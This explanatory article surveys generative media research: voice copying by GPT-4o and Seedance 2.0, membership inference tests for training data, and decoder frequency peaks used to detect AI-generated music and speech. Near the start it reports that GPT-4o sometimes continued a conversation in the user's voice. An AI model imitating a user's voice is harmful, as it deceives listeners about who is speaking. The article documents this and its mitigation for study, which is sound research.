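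A speech model can also copy a voice from the current conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In the published example, it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. It probably copied the voice from the context, because GPT-4o receives the user's speech and generates its own in the same sequence. If it fails to keep the speakers apart, it may continue the conversation in the user's voice instead of the assistant's.

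A speech model can copy a voice from its input, much as a chatbot can copy its system prompt, even if the copied material was not in the training data. OpenAI restricted its model to preset voices and added a classifier that checks whether the speech still matches the selected voice. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. This check is easier than looking for stored songs because the operator knows which voice should be speaking and has a sample of it.

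### A voice from one photograph

A case involving ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 is harder to explain. In February 2026, while the model was in testing, Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology outlet MediaStorm, gave it a photograph of his face. TechNode reports that the model produced speech nearly identical to his real voice, although he had supplied no recording. According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

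The model may have recalled Pan from its training data. He is a popular video creator, so footage that pairs his face with his voice and workplace is publicly available. TechNode describes Seedance 2.0 as a diffusion model with two branches that produce picture and sound together. If such a model trained on many of his videos, it could learn to associate his face with his voice. Alternatively, a separate component might have recognised him and passed his name to the generator, which would still be recall, but from a name rather than directly from a face.

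Alternatively, the model may have inferred a suitable voice by combining clues to his sex and age from his face with a typical way of speaking for an online presenter. The result could sound familiar to Pan without being a copy of his voice. Neither report includes a measurement from voice recognition software or a comparison with other men his age, or establishes whether his videos were in the training data.

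A view from behind is weak evidence of recall, because a model can guess the back of a person's head and clothes from the front. The office could be much stronger evidence if it had features that were not in the photograph, such as the position of a staircase or the layout of the next room. A generic modern office would be weak evidence. Comparing rooms that appeared in Pan's videos with rooms he had never filmed would help, since a model that had learned from the videos should be accurate only about the filmed ones.

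If the voice was as close as Pan thought, the model more plausibly recalled it than inferred it from the face. People with similar faces can have quite different voices, so the model should not be able to produce a near-identical voice from a face alone. Pan's experience justifies suspicion of memorisation but does not prove it, because he knew whose voice he was listening for, and one example does not show how often the model gets a voice right.

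A test could separate the two explanations by comparing well-known video creators with people who have no recordings online, matched for age, sex, accent and style of speaking. For each person, a tester would upload a new photograph and generate speech with several seeds, using a fresh account so that the system could not draw on the user's earlier recordings. Voice recognition software would then compare the speech with the person's real voice and with the voices of 19 similar people.

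The model should do about equally well for both groups if it only inferred voices from faces, but much better for the well-known people if it recalled individuals. With 20 people in a group, random guessing would rank the correct voice first for one person on average, and for five or more people only about 0.3% of the time. The tester could also alter the well-known people's photographs so that they were no longer recognisable but appeared to be the same age and sex. A large fall in accuracy would be further evidence that the model had recognised them.

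ByteDance responded within days. The operators of Jimeng, its app for the model, said they would no longer accept realistic photographs or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone reports that the system blocked uploads of celebrities' faces. The reported statements did not explain where Pan's voice came from.

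These restrictions make it harder to imitate another person from a photograph, but they do not remove any voice from the model's weights. A name or a description might still lead the model to reproduce one. The restrictions also make the test harder for outsiders to run. Once users have recorded their voice for verification, a matching voice in the video no longer shows that the model memorized it, because the system already has a sample to copy.

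## Testing whether a work was in the training data

Someone without access to ByteDance's records could try membership inference to find out whether Pan Tianhong's videos were in Seedance 2.0's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set by querying the model.

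Training lowers a model's error on the items in its training set, often leaving it slightly lower than the error on similar items outside the set. To test a photograph on a diffusion model, a tester can add noise to it, have the model estimate the noise, and measure how far off the estimate is. On an autoregressive model, the tester can calculate how probable the photograph's tokens are. If the error is below a chosen threshold, or the probability is above one, the test classes the photograph as a member of the training set. This method, called membership inference, can succeed where extraction fails, because a model can have a lower error on a photograph and still be unable to generate anything that resembles it.

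These measurements need the model's weights or internal values. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier methods relied on error values, token probabilities or specially trained substitute models, which testers of commercial multimedia systems often cannot get. A tester with only black-box access usually has to compare the work with the system's output.

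### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 for guessing). But the AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including some that would flag half of the works a developer never used.

The detection rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful than AUC for supporting an accusation that a work was used in training. It is the share of members that a test identifies when it wrongly flags no more than, for example, 1% of non-members. Suppose one test identifies 10% of members with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, while another gives all members slightly higher scores on average. Both can have an AUC of 0.55. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first test identifies about 11% of members, while the second identifies only 1.6% if its scores follow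 a bell curve.

### Pooling weak evidence from many recordings

In December 2025, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tested four open models. AudioGen and FIGARO are autoregressive, and AudioLDM2 and TANGO are diffusion models. FIGARO produces musical notation (MIDI files), while the others produce sound. The researchers took members from each model's training data and non-members from the portion its developers had set aside for testing. They applied six membership tests to each model, and the table gives the best result for each measure:

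| Model | Training data | AUC for one item | Members found at 1% false positives | Items needed for a pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 1.4% | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 files | 0.52 | 1.2% | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 3.5% | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 16.7% | 20 |

The tests were about as accurate as guessing on single items for every model except TANGO. Proboszcz and colleagues attribute this exception to TANGO's smaller training set, which makes overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) easier to detect.

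The last column is for dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once. The researchers combined several membership tests into one score per item. They then compared the average scores of the suspected members and an equal number of non-members, using a standard statistical test at the 1% significance level.

Averaging helps because random variation between items partly cancels out, while a consistent difference remains. Suppose that members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. For one item the AUC is only about 0.53. With n items in each group, the expected difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

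z = 0.1 × √(n ÷ 2)

With 200 items in each group, the expected z is 1, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,800 it is 3. If there were no real difference, a z of 3 or more would occur only about once in 740 tests. Even with an expected z of 3, about a quarter of tests with 1,800 items in each group would fall below the 2.33 needed for significance at 1%.

The same formula roughly explains the result for TANGO. An AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations, which gives an expected z of 2.4 with only 20 items in each group.

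Proboszcz and colleagues acknowledge that most artists do not have enough recordings for the other models. At ten seconds per clip, 900 clips last two and a half hours, the length of 50 three-minute songs. But an artist could not cut 50 songs into 900 clips and count each as separate evidence. Clips from one song share instruments, voices and recording conditions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A record company with thousands of songs is more likely to have enough recordings.

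### Tests on music models

Access to the model's weights improves the results only slightly. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise to a four-second clip and had the model remove it. They then searched for the smallest extra disturbance that would make the restored clip sound worse by a fixed amount. They expected clips from the training data to withstand a larger disturbance because the model had learned to restore them.

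The test covered two models, DiffWave and MusicLDM, and two music collections, one of solo piano and one of many genres. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method identified 18% to 20% of the training examples for DiffWave and 13% to 14% for MusicLDM. The best earlier methods identified 8% to 12%. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.67. For MusicLDM on piano music, the rate rose only from 10% to 13%, and the margins of error overlap. An outsider could not run the test on a commercial service because it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

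*Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) tested MuseGAN, an older design in which one network generates music and another learns to tell it from real music. The researchers used the second network's confidence to pick out the training examples, and were right 50.36% of the time on average, about as good as guessing. They then trained a version on only a tenth of the data, for ten times as long, to encourage overfitting. The success rate fell to 11%, which they describe as even worse, but only about 10% of the pieces in that experiment were from the training data, so guessing would have been right about 10% of the time and this result is also close to chance.

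*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict all this. It reports accuracies of 97.1% to 98.6% on AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango. The system writes a caption for a track, asks the target model for music that fits the caption, and converts both recordings into lists of numbers. A classifier then decides whether the track was in the training data. The researchers trained the classifier on two of the models and tested it on the third.

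The members were about 1,000 documented training tracks per model. The researchers generated the non-members with another AI system, Jam, using the members' captions so that genre and instruments would match. The classifier could therefore have learned to tell the original tracks from Jam's output without learning anything about the target model's training data.

Several results fit this explanation. The most accurate version used DAC, a representation chosen to pick up low-level acoustic detail. Ten training pairs were enough for 96.6% accuracy on AudioLDM2. Classifiers also transferred well between AudioLDM2 and Stable Audio Open. For both models, the members came from the same music archive and the non-members all came from Jam. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how closely Stable Audio Open's outputs resembled the original tracks, giving averages of 7.44 out of 10 for members and 6.94 for non-members.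 That difference is much smaller than 98.6% accuracy would suggest.

Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they constructed the non-members. A simple control would be to hide the target model's output from the classifier. If the classifier still reached 98% from the candidate tracks alone, it would not be testing membership. Another control would be to include real songs released after the model's training. A musician needs to know how often the audit would wrongly flag such songs, but the published false-positive rates cover only mistakes on Jam's music.

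### How VidLeaks tests a video

Comparing videos poses a similar problem, and video also changes over time. *VidLeaks* starts with only the candidate video. A public captioning model (Gemini Pro in the main experiments) describes the video, and the tester gives this description to the video generator several times. The method then calculates two scores from the outputs.

One score uses CLIP to measure how closely the generated frames match the candidate video's keyframes, a small selection that represents its main content. For each generated frame, it averages the highest similarities to the keyframes, typically the top three, and then averages the results over all generated frames. The score uses only keyframes because most frames of a video are redundant, and comparing all of them would obscure a match with the few that the model memorized. In the test with the least information, a plain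 frame-by-frame comparison had an AUC of 0.73 on AnimateDiff, while the full method had 0.83.

The other score measures whether repeated generations develop in the same way. For frame i of a generated video, the method calculates

Cᵢ = ½ × (similarity to the previous frame + similarity to the first frame)

It then takes the standard deviation of Cᵢ across the repeated generations and averages this over all the frames. If three generations give 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 at one frame, the scene is changing in nearly the same way each time. Values of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 have a standard deviation ten times as large. A low average suggests that the model learned a particular video, because a description it hadn't seen in training should leave more room for variation.

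What the tester knows determines how to combine the scores. With examples of known members and non-members, the tester can train a classifier. With known non-members only, the tester can measure how unusual the candidate's scores are. With neither, the tester simply adds the two scores with fixed weights. The table gives the AUC for each case, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%:

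| Video model | Known members and non-members | Known non-members only | No known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 0.93 / 50% | 0.89 / 28% | 0.83 / 13% |
| Mira | 0.87 / 12% | 0.85 / 9% | 0.78 / 5% |
| InstructVideo | 0.98 / 45% | 0.98 / 59% | 0.97 / 62% |

These results are much stronger than those for most audio models, but the detection rates are imprecise. Each model had about 500 members and 500 non-members, and the tests with known examples used only a fifth of the non-members, about 100 videos, for evaluation. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore allows only one false alarm, so one unusual video can change the detection rate considerably. This may be why the detection rate for InstructVideo rises as the tester knows less.

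A test with an AUC of 0.78 can also lead to very unreliable accusations. Suppose an auditor without known examples checks many videos against Mira, and one in 100 was in its training data. At a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 5%, about 95% of the flagged videos would be false alarms.

The members came from the models' training collections, WebVid-10M and MiraData, while the non-members came from Panda-70M. To see how much this difference mattered, the researchers trained a classifier on the original videos, without access to the generators. Its AUC was 0.68 for AnimateDiff, 0.75 for InstructVideo and 0.82 for Mira. For Mira, this was better than VidLeaks' result without known examples.

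The VidLeaks paper argues that the difference between collections cannot explain its results, because VidLeaks did worst on Mira, where that difference was largest, and best on InstructVideo. VidLeaks also found many more members at a low false-positive rate than the classifier did. This is good evidence that VidLeaks detects something beyond the visible difference between collections, at least for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo. But it may not be detecting memory of individual videos. A model trained on WebVid-10M may give most of its output the look of that collection, which would raise the score of any video with the same look, even one that wasn't in the training data.

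This is a serious possibility because new captions worked better than the ones the model was trained on. Given known examples of videos that were and weren't in the training data, the test on AnimateDiff reached an AUC of 0.89 with the original captions and 0.98 with new captions from another model, Doubao. If the model recalled individual videos, the original captions might be expected to work best as cues. The paper's explanation is that the new captions draw out more of what the model memorized because they are more detailed. Testing videos that came from the same source as WebVid-10M but were left out of training would help to decide between these explanations.

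All three generators are open models with documented training data, which the researchers needed to check their answers. The method has not been validated on commercial systems such as Sora and Veo, whose prompt rewriters could also alter the caption.

### Feeding a model its own output

For images, Łapacz and Pawlak (June 2026) used repetition differently in *Anchored or Drifting*. They gave a model a picture, had it regenerate part of the picture, and used the result as the next input. With a diffusion model, each step added a fixed amount of noise and then removed it. The model never saw the original after the first step, so any details that survived had to come from the previous output or the weights. Pictures from the training data tended to stay closer to the original than other pictures did.

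The researchers examined the drift by training small diffusion models on 100 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Images from outside the training set moved 1.5 to 2 times as far as training images, and more than 90% of them moved closer to the training set.

The researchers also covered part of each picture before giving it to DiT-MoE-XL, a larger diffusion model, then checked whether the output was more similar to the original than to ten other pictures of the same category. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. With 60% of the picture covered, the output was closest to the original for 31% of training pictures and 7% of pictures outside the training data. Since all 11 candidates showed the same kind of object, the model must have retained something specific about many training pictures.

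Łapacz and Pawlak then added measurements of the drift to existing membership tests. For DiT-MoE-XL, this raised the share of members found by a test based on the noise error from 1.4% to 26.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The strongest existing test improved only from 74.8% to 77.0%. For another diffusion model, UViT-T2I-Deep, the best result was still only 8.7%. The gains did not come just from making more requests, because the strongest test for DiT-MoE-XL fell to 72.3% when the researchers used the same computing time on separately altered copies of the picture.

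The drift measurements also reduced the number of pooled items needed for a significant result in 61 of 86 settings, in some cases from 300–500 to under 150.

### When a test detects date or style

Pooling makes any consistent difference between two groups more statistically significant, whatever its cause. If a photographer compares old pictures that may have been in the training data with new ones that were certainly not, the old pictures may score 0.1 standard deviations higher because their style is more common in the training set. With 1,800 pictures in each group, the expected z would again be 3 even if the model had been trained on none of them, and adding more pictures would make the false result look more certain.

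Research on text models shows how large this problem can be. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after January 1, 2023. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a program that only counted words, without access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best membership test on the same articles.

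*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that, apart from dates, small differences in how researchers collect the two sets can reveal membership, and that unusual items may remain easy to tell apart even when the sets look alike on average. The same weakness affects image research. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent text and image benchmarks with simple classifiers that did not use the model under test. Most benchmarks had severe differences between members and non-members, and only one, LAION-MI, was mostly unaffected.

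Even a random split can produce groups that differ systematically if developers clean them differently. For example, they might remove near-identical copies of photographs from the training set but not from the set held back for testing. Repeated photographs would then be more common among non-members. To avoid this, developers would have to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

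Wang and colleagues found a way to create comparable groups after a model has been trained. Developers of some open models publish the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Because the developers shuffled the data, the items used before a copy was saved should resemble those used later. The earlier items are members for that copy, and the later ones are non-members.

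The experiment used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Programs without access to the models had an AUC of about 0.5, which confirmed that the groups were similar. Six published membership tests then scored between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, so none did significantly better than guessing. The result does not rule out detection on particular kinds of text, such as computer code, where earlier studies had more success.

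Stronger tests require many additional models for comparison. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that even these tests stay below an AUC of 0.7 when developers train a model in the usual way, with one pass over the data. More passes made training examples easier to detect. Repetition may therefore partly explain why TANGO and some image models leak more than language models.

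The results on text also give reason for caution about the language experiments in *Anchored or Drifting*. These used MIMIR, a benchmark in which, according to Wang and colleagues, word counts alone can distinguish training texts from others with an AUC of 0.86 for some groups of texts. For mathematical texts in MIMIR, the drift measurements raised the detection rate of one test from 30.8% to 75.9%, but part of this increase could reflect differences between the training texts and the others. The image experiments are more convincing because they used the training and test portions of public collections, and the covered-picture test looked for details of individual photographs.

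The method with saved copies could also work for media generators if the developers shuffled the data and published the order. It would give a much better estimate of VidLeaks' accuracy than comparing two collections.

### What a result could prove in a dispute

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests cannot provide convincing evidence against a commercial developer. A claimant would have to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had trained the same model without the disputed work. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without the work. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know the training data or procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive.

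Testing other works that were certainly absent does not solve the problem, because the model could by chance do unusually well on the disputed one. Comparing a published work with a similar unpublished one does not always help either. Suppose a label releases one song and leaves a similar one unreleased. Fans upload covers and remixes of the released song, and a developer trains a model on those but not on the original recording. The released song may then score higher than the unreleased one.

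Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests frequently flag items that closely resemble a training example but were not used in training. A developer could discredit an auditor in court by showing the judge these false alarms. In their view, a test can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but not which of them it was trained on. For example, a test might not distinguish a photograph used in training from another taken at the same event a second later.

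A creator who plans ahead can get better evidence by choosing something at random before publication. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model trained on the article, it should find the chosen number more probable than most alternatives. The creator ranks all the possible choices by the model's error. If the real choice is among the lowest k out of M, the chance of a false accusation is at most

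k ÷ M

A photo agency could similarly choose one of 10,000 border patterns at random and publish its pictures only with that border. If the agency counted a match whenever the chosen pattern was among the 50 with the lowest model error, the false-positive rate would be at most 0.5%. This holds whatever the style of the pictures or the rest of the training data, as long as the choice was random and could not have influenced the model in any other way. But the pattern must survive the developer's processing, and AudioSeal's watermark mostly did not survive MusicGen's encoder. The agency also needs to measure the model's error for each pattern, which many commercial services do not allow.

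A close, extended copy in the output also avoids the problem, since a model would be very unlikely to produce one without training on the work. Ordinary membership and dataset inference are better for deciding which collections to investigate, or for supporting a request for the developer's records. Łapacz and Pawlak describe their results as statistical evidence rather than definitive proof, to be read alongside other evidence.

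A negative result does not show that the developer left a work out of training. With most audio models, the tests missed nearly all the recordings known to be in the training data, so a musician whose song is not detected has learned almost nothing about whether it was used. Proboszcz and colleagues recommend that developers document their training data and keep a comparable portion out of training. Auditors could then use the excluded works as non-members in a pooled test, although they would still have to trust the developer's account of which works it had excluded.

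## What the signal reveals about a generator's architecture

The design of a generator's decoder affects every output in the same way. It can leave a regular mark, called an architecture fingerprint, which an observer can measure in the finished file without sending the system any requests. By contrast, a single song or photograph in the training data has so little effect on most models that membership inference may need hundreds of items to find a trace.

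Such a mark could support three claims of increasing strength: that a machine made the file, that a particular model made it, and that the model has particular settings, such as a layer that quadruples the sampling rate. Most experiments test only whether a machine made the file. A detector can recognise 99% of generated songs without showing which model made them or how that model works.

### Why a decoder leaves evenly spaced peaks

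Many music generators work on compressed sound, which has far fewer values per second than the finished recording. The decoder raises that rate, a step called upsampling, often with transposed convolutions. A transposed convolution with a stride of k inserts k − 1 zeros after each value, then applies a short filter learned in training. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the streaming company Deezer, shows why this leaves a pattern.

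Suppose that a layer with a stride of 4 receives 8,000 values per second, and that every value is 1. After the layer inserts the zeros, the sequence is

1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

at 32,000 values per second. The pattern repeats 8,000 times a second, so it can contain only frequencies that are multiples of 8,000 hertz. Sound with 32,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 16,000 hertz. The result is three peaks, at 0, 8 and 16 kilohertz (kHz).

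In general, a layer with stride k and input rate f produces kf values per second, which can hold frequencies up to kf ÷ 2. The peaks lie at 0, f, 2f and so on up to that limit, and their number is

⌊k ÷ 2⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A stride of 8 gives five peaks and a stride of 5 gives three.

The signals inside a real network vary, but their average is usually nonzero because layers add fixed offsets and some discard negative values. This average behaves like the row of ones. The zeros also create copies of the rest of the signal's spectrum around each multiple of f.

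The filter can weaken the peaks or, in special cases, cancel them. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, give the condition. With a stride of 4, each output value depends on only every fourth weight of the filter h. If the input is a constant μ, the output at position r in each group of four is

μ · G_r, where G_r = h_r + h_(r+4) + h_(r+8) + …

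If the four sums are equal, the output is constant and the peaks above 0 Hz disappear. If the sums are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, the output repeats these values 8,000 times a second and the peaks remain. Afchar and colleagues think training is unlikely to remove every peak, because the filter has so few weights.

### The peaks of MusicGen's decoder

MusicGen uses a version of EnCodec, a network that compresses sound and restores it. According to Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, this version produces sound at 32 kHz and has a total stride of 640, so the compressed form has 50 steps per second. The codec's settings file on Hugging Face lists upsampling factors of 8, 5, 4 and 4, which multiply to 640. If the decoder applies them in that order, the rule gives the following peaks:

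| Layer | Stride | Input rate (hertz) | Output rate (hertz) | Peaks the layer adds (hertz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 400 | 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| 2 | 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0, 400, 800 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0, 2,000, 4,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0, 8,000, 16,000 |

The settings file does not include the order in which the decoder applies the factors. If the decoder applied them in reverse, its last layer would have a stride of 8 and an input rate of 4 kHz, and would add peaks at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 kHz.

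Each layer also copies the peaks of the layers before it, so the third layer's peaks at multiples of 2 kHz recur up to 16 kHz after the fourth layer. Applying the rule to the total stride of 640 gives up to 321 peaks, 50 Hz apart. For a version of EnCodec with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, Afchar and colleagues calculate 161 peaks.

### What training changes

This derivation doesn't depend on the music in the training data. Afchar and colleagues tested this by training DAC, another audio codec, four times with the same design. Two versions used the same music collection but different random starting weights, and the other two used different collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four, although their heights differed slightly.

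The design determines where the peaks appear, while training affects their heights. Peaks can show that two songs passed through similar decoders, but a musician could not use them to tell whether a developer had trained on a particular recording.

A developer who wanted to hide the design could use another kind of upsampling, such as linear interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values instead of zeros. Afchar and colleagues argue that their result still applies, because interpolation is equivalent to inserting zeros and applying a triangular filter. Interpolation does leave weakened copies of the spectrum, but it keeps a constant input constant, so the peaks at exact multiples of f should vanish at that step. Afchar and colleagues also note that developers use this method less often because it can reproduce high frequencies poorly.

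### Recognising generated music

Afchar and colleagues average the spectrum over a whole track to make the peaks visible. Because the notes change, they blur into a smooth slope, while the decoder's peaks stay in place. The researchers then subtract the smooth background and usually keep only the range from 5 to 16 kHz, where there is less melody. A simple classifier learns how much weight to give each frequency.

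The first test of the classifier used real tracks and copies of them that had passed through one of three open models. The classifier correctly identified 99.87% of the real tracks and at least 99.68% of the processed copies from each model. This is strong evidence that the classifier detects the decoder, because both versions contained the same music.

The test on commercial generators was less controlled, since the real tracks came from a different collection. The classifier recognised every track from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, the versions it was trained on. It also recognised at least 99.9% of tracks from Suno v2 and v3, which were not in its training data, but only 39.83% from Udio 32. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio used a different architecture for the two versions. They could not check this or confirm that the peaks matched Suno's real design, because both systems are closed.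 The classifier's weights had a clear pattern of peaks for Suno but a less distinct one for Udio, so it may have recognised Udio's tracks partly from other features.

*Generalising AI-Music Detection* (Bordovský, 2026) reports more pessimistic results from two measurements that needed no training. The first looked for evenly spaced peaks and had an AUC of 0.37, worse than guessing. Real instruments also produce such peaks. For example, a violin playing a note at 440 hertz has overtones at 880 and 1,320 hertz. The second looked for frequencies that stayed fixed while the music changed. It had an AUC of 0.68 and worked well for AudioLDM and MusicGen, but could not detect Suno or Udio. Bordovský concluded that the polished output of these two systems suppresses the artefact.

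A larger test suggests that Bordovský's measurement was too crude for Suno and Udio. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) trained the Deezer classifier on human music and the output of ten generators. The classifier missed 1.4% of the songs from Suno and 3.6% of those from Udio. It learns which frequencies to examine, whereas Bordovský's measurements had to separate the decoder's regularity from the music's without training. Bordovský also concluded that identifying the output of the best generators requires a trained detector.

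Liu, Meerza and colleagues then left each generator out of the training data in turn. The table shows the share of its tracks that the Deezer classifier missed, for eight of the ten:

| Generator | Missed after training on it | Missed when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
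| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

The classifier therefore learned the marks of particular decoders rather than a general sign of machine-made music. MusicGen and MAGNeT both use EnCodec, so a classifier trained on one would already have learned the peaks of the other. Liu, Meerza and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may also explain why detectors transfer between these models. For a classifier based on peaks, the shared codec is the simpler explanation, since changing the training data did not move DAC's peaks. The good result for Suno is harder to explain. Suno's decoder may resemble another generator's in the collection, but the company has not published the design.

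False alarms matter as much as misses when a streaming service acts on a detector's results. The Deezer classifier correctly labelled 94.4% of 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010 as human, the best result of the nine detectors tested. ResNet18, an image-style network, made almost no errors in the main test but wrongly flagged 71.6% of these tracks as AI-generated. Liu, Meerza and colleagues caution that the Deezer classifier may simply tend to label music as human.

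Even the classifier's 5.6% false alarm rate would affect many musicians. If 200 of 1,000 new tracks were synthetic and the classifier caught 97.2% of them, as it did in the main test, it would flag about 194 synthetic tracks and 45 human ones. Almost one in five flagged tracks would therefore be human-made.

### Compression, noise and changes of speed

Ordinary editing can weaken the peaks, move them or remove them. Liu, Meerza and colleagues altered the generated tracks and tested the detectors again without retraining them. The table compares the Deezer classifier with AST, a much larger network that examines the whole spectrogram:

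| Treatment | Missed by the Deezer classifier | Missed by AST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Loudness adjustment | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Equalisation | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| AAC compression | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| MP3 compression | 12.3% | 24.9% |
| Added noise | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Change of pitch and speed | 93.6% | 4.2% |

Compression and noise hide some peaks but leave the others in place, while changing the pitch or speed moves all of them. Playing a track 10% faster shifts a peak from 8,000 to 8,800 hertz, where the classifier was not trained to detect one. Reducing the sampling rate to 16,000 samples per second removes every peak above 8,000 hertz.

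Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, designed a classifier to withstand changes of speed. Two of them also worked on the original Deezer study. If someone plays a track at α times its normal speed, every frequency f becomes αf. On a logarithmic scale,

log(αf) = log f + log α

so the whole pattern moves by the same distance without changing shape. The classifier slides a learned pattern of peaks along this scale and looks for the best match. The position of that match also reveals how much someone changed the speed.

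The table gives the results for Suno v5 tracks played at random speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original:

| Classifier | Tracks used in training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | Original speed | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| 2025 version | Altered speed | 0.817 | 0.675 |
| 2026 version | Original speed | 0.986 | 0.732 |
| 2026 version | Altered speed | 0.997 | 0.986 |

The new version estimated the speed factor with an average error of 0.0004. Pitch shifts that preserve a track's length were harder to handle because they also stretch the sound in time. Even after training on altered speeds, the classifier had an F1 of 0.279 on pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks. Its AUC was 0.963, so it still scored most generated tracks above real ones, but its threshold was no longer suitable. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or compression, and they note that the classifier needs retraining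 for each new generator.

An unknown change of speed is a bigger problem for someone trying to infer the model's settings. If it moves peaks from 50 to 55 hertz apart, an observer who thinks the file is unaltered will calculate the wrong rate for the compressed signal. The ratios between frequencies stay the same, so any strides inferred from them would still be correct.

### Peaks in synthetic speech

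Speech decoders leave similar marks. Liu and Liu examined OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system with an output rate of 22,050 hertz and strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2. Its third upsampling layer receives 22,050 ÷ 4 = 5,512.5 values per second, so the rule allows a peak at 5,512.5 hertz.

CosyVoice2, another speech system, produces its final waveform with an inverse Fourier transform instead of transposed convolution. Its upsampling layers end at 6,000 steps per second, or one step for every four samples of the 24,000 Hz output. For each step, the network predicts the strength and phase of several frequencies, and the transform turns these into a short piece of sound that overlaps with its neighbors. Any part of the prediction that stays constant therefore repeats 6,000 times a second and can cause a peak at 6 kHz.

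The signal before this stage also has a peak at 2 kHz, which can reappear on either side of each multiple of 6 kHz. One such copy lies at

2 × 6 − 2 = 10 kHz

Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near 6 and 10 kHz in the average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings. This supports their explanation, although the same reasoning also allows peaks at 2, 4, 8 and 12 kHz. Someone who knows the design can work out where peaks may appear, but not which will be strong.

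Their detector checks 23 frequencies calculated from known decoder designs, along with more general features of the sound. On the seven speech generators in its training data, its equal error rate was 0.021%, meaning that false alarms and misses both occurred at that rate at the chosen threshold. When the researchers left one generator out of training at a time, the rate ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.747% for MeloTTS. The general features may account for much of this accuracy, so the scores do not measure how reliable the peaks are by themselves. The test also left out the extra compression that recordings usually undergo when sent by phone or messaging apps.

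### Identifying the model or one of its components

Dugelay and colleagues trained and tested their classifier for each generator against human tracks, so their results do not show that the Suno classifier can distinguish Suno's songs from other generators' songs. To support the claim that Suno v5 made a file, a tester would also have to show that the classifier rejects songs from Udio, MusicGen and other versions of Suno.

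A peak at a single frequency is weak evidence, because different decoders can share it. hubertsiuzdak's *snac_32khz / config.json* lists decoder strides of 8, 8, 3 and 2 for SNAC, another codec with 32,000 samples per second. If SNAC upsamples in the same way as MusicGen's codec, its peaks are 83.3 hertz apart. Both codecs could then have a peak at 8,000 hertz, but only SNAC could have one at 5,333 hertz. An observer who measures the spacing accurately could tell them apart.

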